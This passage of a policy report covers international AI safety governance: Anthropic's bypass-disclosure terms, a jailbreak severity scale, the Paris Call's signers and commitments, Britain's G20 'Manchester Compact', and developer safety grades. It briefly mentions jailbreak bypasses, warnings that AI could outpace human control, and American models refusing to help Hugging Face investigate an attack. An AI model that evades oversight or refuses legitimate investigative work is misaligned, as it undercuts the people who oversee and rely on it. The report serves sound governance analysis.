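The terms on which Anthropic got its models back increased some kinds of disclosure. Besides giving the American government quick notice of serious bypasses, Anthropic promised to let officials test the fixes, show them its misuse reports before publication and join the planned clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

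The result is mixed for allies. The researchers' programme is not limited to officials, and fixes to a model sold worldwide also protect foreign users. But Anthropic promised confidential notice only to the American government. That government's pressure therefore got it more information, while allies still depend on what it or the company chooses to pass on.

A shared severity scale could make the consequences of a report more predictable. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic has said such a scale would help developers and governments discuss the risk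 in consistent terms.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a similar scale but would have CAISI and the National Security Agency run the process. They would reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other models, judge its severity and match the response to the risk, from a simple fix to withdrawing public access. This would answer much of the disclosure argument, since a developer could expect a minor report to have minor consequences. The proposal covers sharing information within the American government but not with allies. Including allies would require rules on how they may use reports, like those the US and the EU agreed for payment data.

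### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

Allies have also tried to agree on common rules without the United States. On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose list of signers changed within a day.

| Published list | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia |
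| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK | The same companies, except Sakana AI |

The first list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The second comes from Government.nl's later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without giving a reason. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signers want immediate results.

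The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Germany and South Korea are on neither list. The declaration therefore covers two of the leading American developers but neither of the governments with direct power over most frontier models. If Washington asked OpenAI to withhold information it had promised to share, the Paris Call would give OpenAI no legal grounds to refuse.

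The strongest commitments concern evaluation and shutdown. Signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Including those stages could matter in a case like the one involving Hugging Face, where the danger came from a test. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse.

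The language on incidents is weaker. The signers recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including warning signs. They do not say who should receive reports or set a deadline, and they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. These criticisms are fair, but companies and governments at least accept in the declaration that near misses are worth reporting, and SB 53 does not require such reports.

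The UK and Japan, both close American allies, signed the Paris Call. Britain had only recently regained its early access to American models. Both governments evidently did not think that signing a French-led declaration would endanger their relations with Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI signed too, so the Paris Call connects American developers with allied governments, at least on paper.

### Proposals for wider agreements

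Several groups of countries are working on overlapping agreements. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign, but the Paris Call, which France led seven weeks later, cites that appeal as part of the groundwork. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The UN could include every country, but a deadline from its Secretary-General does not bind any of them.

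Britain's plan centres on the G20, whose members include the United States, China, the EU, Japan and India. This gives it an advantage over the Paris Call, because the governments of nearly all frontier developers would be present. A letter of 29 November from AISI's directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, prompted the plan (de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026)). It warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI called this highly uncertain. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

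The same news report attributes to AISI the claim that AI improving itself without human help "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter. The passages Burnham read out are more cautious, so the news report may overstate how alarmed AISI is.

Burnham set out four principles for an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good, and bad actors should not have access to it. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

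Reporting and independent checks are the parts of the plan most exposed to a new cut-off. A foreign expert inside an American company could not check its models if an order barred foreigners from using them. Burnham hopes for agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 but acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. For now, the plan is evidence that Britain still wants shared rules after losing early access in September, but not that Washington or Beijing will accept them.

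### Safety practices of American, European and Chinese developers

Common rules would matter less if new domestic developers adopted high standards on their own. Published commitments and outside grades give a rough idea of whether they would. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published an *AI Safety Index* that graded eight developers on risk assessment, safety plans, governance and openness.

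| Developer | Home | EU code's safety chapter, August 2025 | Paris Call | Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Signed | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Signed | Signed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | Signed | Did not sign | C |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | Signed | Not listed | D |
| Meta | US | Refused | Did not sign | D |
| Mistral | France | Signed | Signed | Not graded |
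| Z.ai | China | Not a signatory | Not listed | D |
| DeepSeek | China | Not a signatory | Not listed | D |
| Alibaba | China | Not a signatory | Not listed | D− |

Three leading American developers received higher grades than everyone else, but Meta and xAI, which are also American, received the same grade as the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek. This suggests that a new domestic developer in any country would probably start with weaker practices than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it would have less money and fewer safety staff. Its model would usually also be less capable, which reduces the danger.

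The comparison has several weaknesses. The grades are a year old, and they favor companies that publish a lot. Chinese developers must also follow domestic rules, including security assessments for public chatbots, that deal more with content than with dangerous abilities. The index did not grade Mistral, so it provides no evidence about European developers. Mistral's signatures show that it accepts the EU's code and the Paris Call in principle, but not how well it follows them.

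Even leading AI companies' published promises are an imperfect guide to their safety practices. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including those on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that this may have broken the state's SB 53. The accusation is not a court finding, but if it is right, an ally that stayed with OpenAI for its higher standards would have been relying partly on documents that did not exist.

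The safety of many domestic models would also depend on the foreign model they were built from. A government that adapts an open-weight model inherits its training, and the changes sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. A national developer that started from a model with safeguards as weak as Kimi K3's would have to add its own, and the original developer would probably never hear about any incident that followed.

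### The case for more producers

More producers could also strengthen shared safety work. A country that trains or adapts its own models needs people who can test them, and those people can check foreign models too. Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise would help. Other countries' interest in that expertise predates the cut-off. In April, Britain's technology secretary said that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and that many countries wanted to learn from AISI. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) links this interest to AISI's tests of Mythos.

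The Hugging Face case gives this argument some support. Hugging Face, which was not the model's developer, caught the attack and investigated it with a non-American model after American ones refused. If every capable model had come from the same few American companies, Hugging Face would have had fewer ways to analyse what happened. But the case shows the value of an alternative supplier more than that of many separate national systems.

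A state with its own developers also has more reason to care about the rules, but it may want weaker ones. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed the EU to rely on self-regulation for the most general AI models, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The EU adopted binding rules anyway. France now leads an effort to agree on safety standards, so a government can protect its developer and also support common rules.

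The list of Paris Call signers does not settle whether having a domestic AI developer leads a country to support common rules. France, Canada and the UK signed alongside companies based there (Mistral, Cohere and Synthesia), and Japan signed although Sakana AI was no longer on the later list. But Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed without a company of their own on the list, so a domestic developer is evidently not necessary for support. Having one does not guarantee support either, since the two countries that produce nearly all frontier models did not sign.

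Governments' fears may affect their support for common safety rules more than what they produce. According to the Stanford FSI memo, many countries with more urgent economic problems give little weight to safety commitments about catastrophic risks. A serious attack could change this. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He presented his plan for a G20 agreement at the same hearing.
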